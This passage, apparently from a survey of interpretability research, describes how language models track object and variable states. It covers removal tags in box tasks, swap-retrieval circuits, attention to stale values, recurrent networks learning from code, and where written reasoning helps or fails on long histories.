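Removal is harder to study, because a model that handles it correctly doesn't name the removed object. The researchers compared CodeLlama-13B's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the spoon from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object's score rose the least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a box not mentioned in the removal sentence.

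To find the source of this effect, the researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as "never there", "there" or "removed". The probes could detect "removed" at both the object's word and the box number. The researchers then erased the part of the vector that the probes were reading. Erasing it at the object's word in the early layers made the model name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect.

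The model therefore relies on a tag attached to "spoon", not to "spoon in Box 2". The tag suppresses the word whichever box the question is about. This is enough for the standard test, where each object exists only once. The information needed for a more careful answer is present at the box number, but the model doesn't use it, and it becomes harder to read as the list of operations grows.

Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed the same change in ranking, including some not trained on code. Suppression was usually stronger when the removal concerned the box in question, which suggests that the models also have a weaker mechanism that takes the box into account. It is still unclear how the last token picks up the tag. The researchers tested whether this works through positions, as "put" does, but patching the removal sentence changed the answer as predicted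 in only about 15% of cases.

"Move" behaves like a combination of "remove" and "put". "Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1" adds a removal tag to the coin and links it to Box 1, and erasing either signal has the same effect as it does in the corresponding operation. The link to Box 1 presumably has to outweigh the tag when the question is about Box 1.

### Mistakes that the tag predicts

If removal ignores the box, models should make mistakes that the standard test can't reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations:

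- *Wrong box:* The ring is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the ring from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain it.
- *Two copies:* There is a ring in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a ring.
- *Put back:* The text removes the ring from one box and then puts it in another.

They measured how often each model wrongly left out the object, and then how often erasing the tag brought it back:

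| Situation | CodeLlama-13B leaves it out | Erasing restores it | Llama-3.1-70B leaves it out | Erasing restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two copies | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The second situation is the best test. In the first, the instruction makes no sense as written, and a human reader might assume it meant the ring in Box 3. With two copies, the instruction is clear, and both models still make the predicted mistake. Erasing the tag at the layer where this worked best corrects nearly three quarters of these cases.

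Erasing worked less well when the text put the object back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also work out which operation came last, and that erasing a tag doesn't help with this. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed here, so the 50% in its last column comes from only about three prompts. Its near-perfect score also shows that a later "put" can override the tag in the larger model.

### Do other models use the same circuit?

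Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different operation in four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Their prompts describe three boxes, swap the contents of two of them, and ask about one. A model could update both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and, when asked about a swapped box, look up what the other swapped box originally held.

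Patching supported the second method. Information about the object went from its first mention to the answer without passing through the updated box. Patching the vector at the position where the answer begins had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. This agrees with the finding that models don't work out the answer until they reach the question.

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The full model reached 100%, and random sets of heads reached 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. The circuits in the other models also recovered most or all of the full models' accuracy. The models share a strategy, but not strictly the same circuit, because their heads find the right entry in different ways. In Gemma-2-9B, the query and the keys both contain a label for the entry, and attention goes where the labels match. Changing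 the label in the query redirected attention, and also making the same change to the keys cancelled the effect. In the two Llama models, changing the query had little effect, changing the keys had a large one, and the two changes together didn't cancel out. Gemma-3-12B followed the Gemma-2-9B pattern only weakly.

These experiments used one relevant swap, so the model had to redirect its search only once. With a chain of swaps, it would have to combine the redirections, which small networks learned to do with a scan. Neither study shows how a pretrained model would do this.

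Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found some evidence that a model carries a state forward before it reaches the question. They gave gemma-4-26b histories with two swaps and replaced its internal vectors at the last operation with vectors from a different history. The model gave locations that fit the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the test, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham replacement. When asked about the operation that differed between the two histories, the model still correctly reported the version in its own history in all 48 cases. The vectors at the last operation therefore seem to contain some of the effects of earlier operations, which a model wouldn't need if it only looked things up at the end. But this evidence comes from a single model, and the rates after the sham replacement are high.

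### Looking things up instead of tracking them

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (April 2026), Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind give a general reason to expect transformers to look information up. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a network that computes each state from the previous one soon runs out of layers. They argue that transformers do well anyway because they can go back to the whole text, which turns state tracking into retrieval. For example, remembering one early symbol across a long gap was hard for recurrent networks in the 1990s, but a transformer can look the symbol up. It can also keep the states of different objects apart and update each separately.

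The box experiments fit this account well. It also predicts errors when a model reaches a conclusion too deep in its layers. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. A model may work out in its middle layers that this is a river bank, but the early layers at later words can't use that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank and then said that Fred would probably find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often.

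In another example, the text doesn't contain the state. Gemini 3 (Fast) was asked to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The model could have avoided the contradiction by checking its earlier answers, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure.

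Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as an inefficient way around the depth limit and recommend adding recurrence to transformers. They accept that a scan would need far fewer layers than one per step, but argue that proving a solution exists doesn't show that networks can learn it. The permutation models did learn scans, though they were trained with the correct state as a label after every input.

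Counting identical items in a list tests the argument well because looking things up doesn't help. Every item changes the total, but the total can't be read from any single item. If a model writes a note partway through, it is hard to match the note to a place in the list because all the items look the same. Dai and Fan gave this task to 205 models. The models counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Turning on written reasoning left the median unchanged across 77 models, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

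By contrast, when models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could handle, by a median factor of 4.6. The difference between the tasks makes sense if written reasoning helps mainly when the model can find its place in the original text. Finding the next input was also the likely weak point of the small networks that wrote out their states.

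### When old values win

Retrieval can fail even when only the latest value matters. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a variable new values and then asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on equally long texts without reassignments, but got worse as the number of old values grew. In 331 of its 333 mistakes, it gave an old value of the right variable.

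The model still contained the current value when it answered with an old one. In a related test with dialogues, a linear probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in such cases, compared with at most 6.4% with shuffled labels. After adjusting for length, the old values' share of the attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model was wrong than when it was right.

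This is the flip-flop problem with old values as the distractions. Together, the old values can receive more attention than the current one. Guo and colleagues show this mathematically for a one-layer model and also provide causal evidence. In Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of such mistakes on new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. In larger models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of the mistakes without retraining.

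At least one failure of the small networks also occurs in models with billions of parameters, and the cause looks similar. Stronger models can stay accurate with more old values in the prompt. With 256 old values and brief reasoning, GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

### Variables in running code

Code is a natural source of training data for state tracking because programs sometimes print their variables. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) represented the shuffling of five objects as Python sessions. Each command rearranges the values of five variables, and occasional print statements show part of the result. The model learns only by predicting the next token, as in ordinary pretraining.

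Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands and varied the number of commands between prints from one to four. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as prints became less frequent. When a command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task. The printed values play the same role as states in a chain of thought. Without them, the model has to combine several rearrangements internally.

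A transformer with 280 million parameters, trained from scratch on such sessions, also failed to learn the task. DeltaNet, a recurrent network of the same size, learned it in all five training runs and stayed accurate on sessions longer than those in training. The successful version multiplies its state at each step by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number between 0 and 2. For two variables, take k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix exchanges the two values exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, and the difference between them is lost. A version of DeltaNet restricted to values of β up to 1 did not learn the task reliably. In the successful network, one attention-like head set β to 2 almost all the time, and limiting that head's β reduced accuracy, while limiting any other head in its layer did not.

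Real programs are harder because they don't always show what happened. If a program swaps two variables depending on a random number, the model can only keep probabilities for the two outcomes until a print statement reveals which one occurred. Siems and colleagues show that DeltaNet and similar networks can have trouble with this too, because the numbers representing the probabilities may shrink towards zero.

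It's unclear how much real code depends on long chains of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* counted the steps in short Python functions where changing a variable could affect the final output. Many functions had very few such steps, but many others had a lot, like the harder artificial problems.

### The strongest models, with and without written reasoning

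The effect of written reasoning is particularly clear in an experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*. A model manages a few files, some of them locked, and must not move or delete a locked one. From time to time a message says that a file's lock has changed, but not whether it is now locked. Each lock is therefore a parity machine, and the model has to work out its state from the starting value and the number of changes. The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file hit a locked one:

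| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

Deleting the reasoning after each turn kept the rates low, so the model didn't need its old notes in these short episodes. The notes could also cause errors. In one test, an earlier note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and a message then announced a change. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were absent. With new reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases.

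The content of the reasoning also mattered, since a row of dots of the same length didn't help. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that reasoning even though the messages in its own history contradicted it. The networks trained on ELIZA conversations relied on earlier text in a similar way, but they had learned to do so from those conversations alone.

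Reasoning has not removed the problem for long histories. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, and asked what was in one slot. After reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. Another nine of Opus 4.8's answers ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the current contents, which suggests that they could read the state but often couldn't reconstruct it from the log.

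In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models must reproduce the complete state of a small artificial world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. If each event carried an independent 5% risk of a lasting error, accuracy would have fallen a little faster, to about 4% after 64 events.

In 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when the text set each variable once or overwrote it with new values. When the text computed a variable's new value from its old one, or swapped variables' values, accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, tested without reasoning, picked the correct final state from five options about 90% of the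 time for overwritten variables, but were at chance for swaps at every length. These are their best results across six ways of presenting the same problems, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the failure on swaps.

The box task is a form of overwriting, since its operations specify where each object goes. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a long series of swaps.
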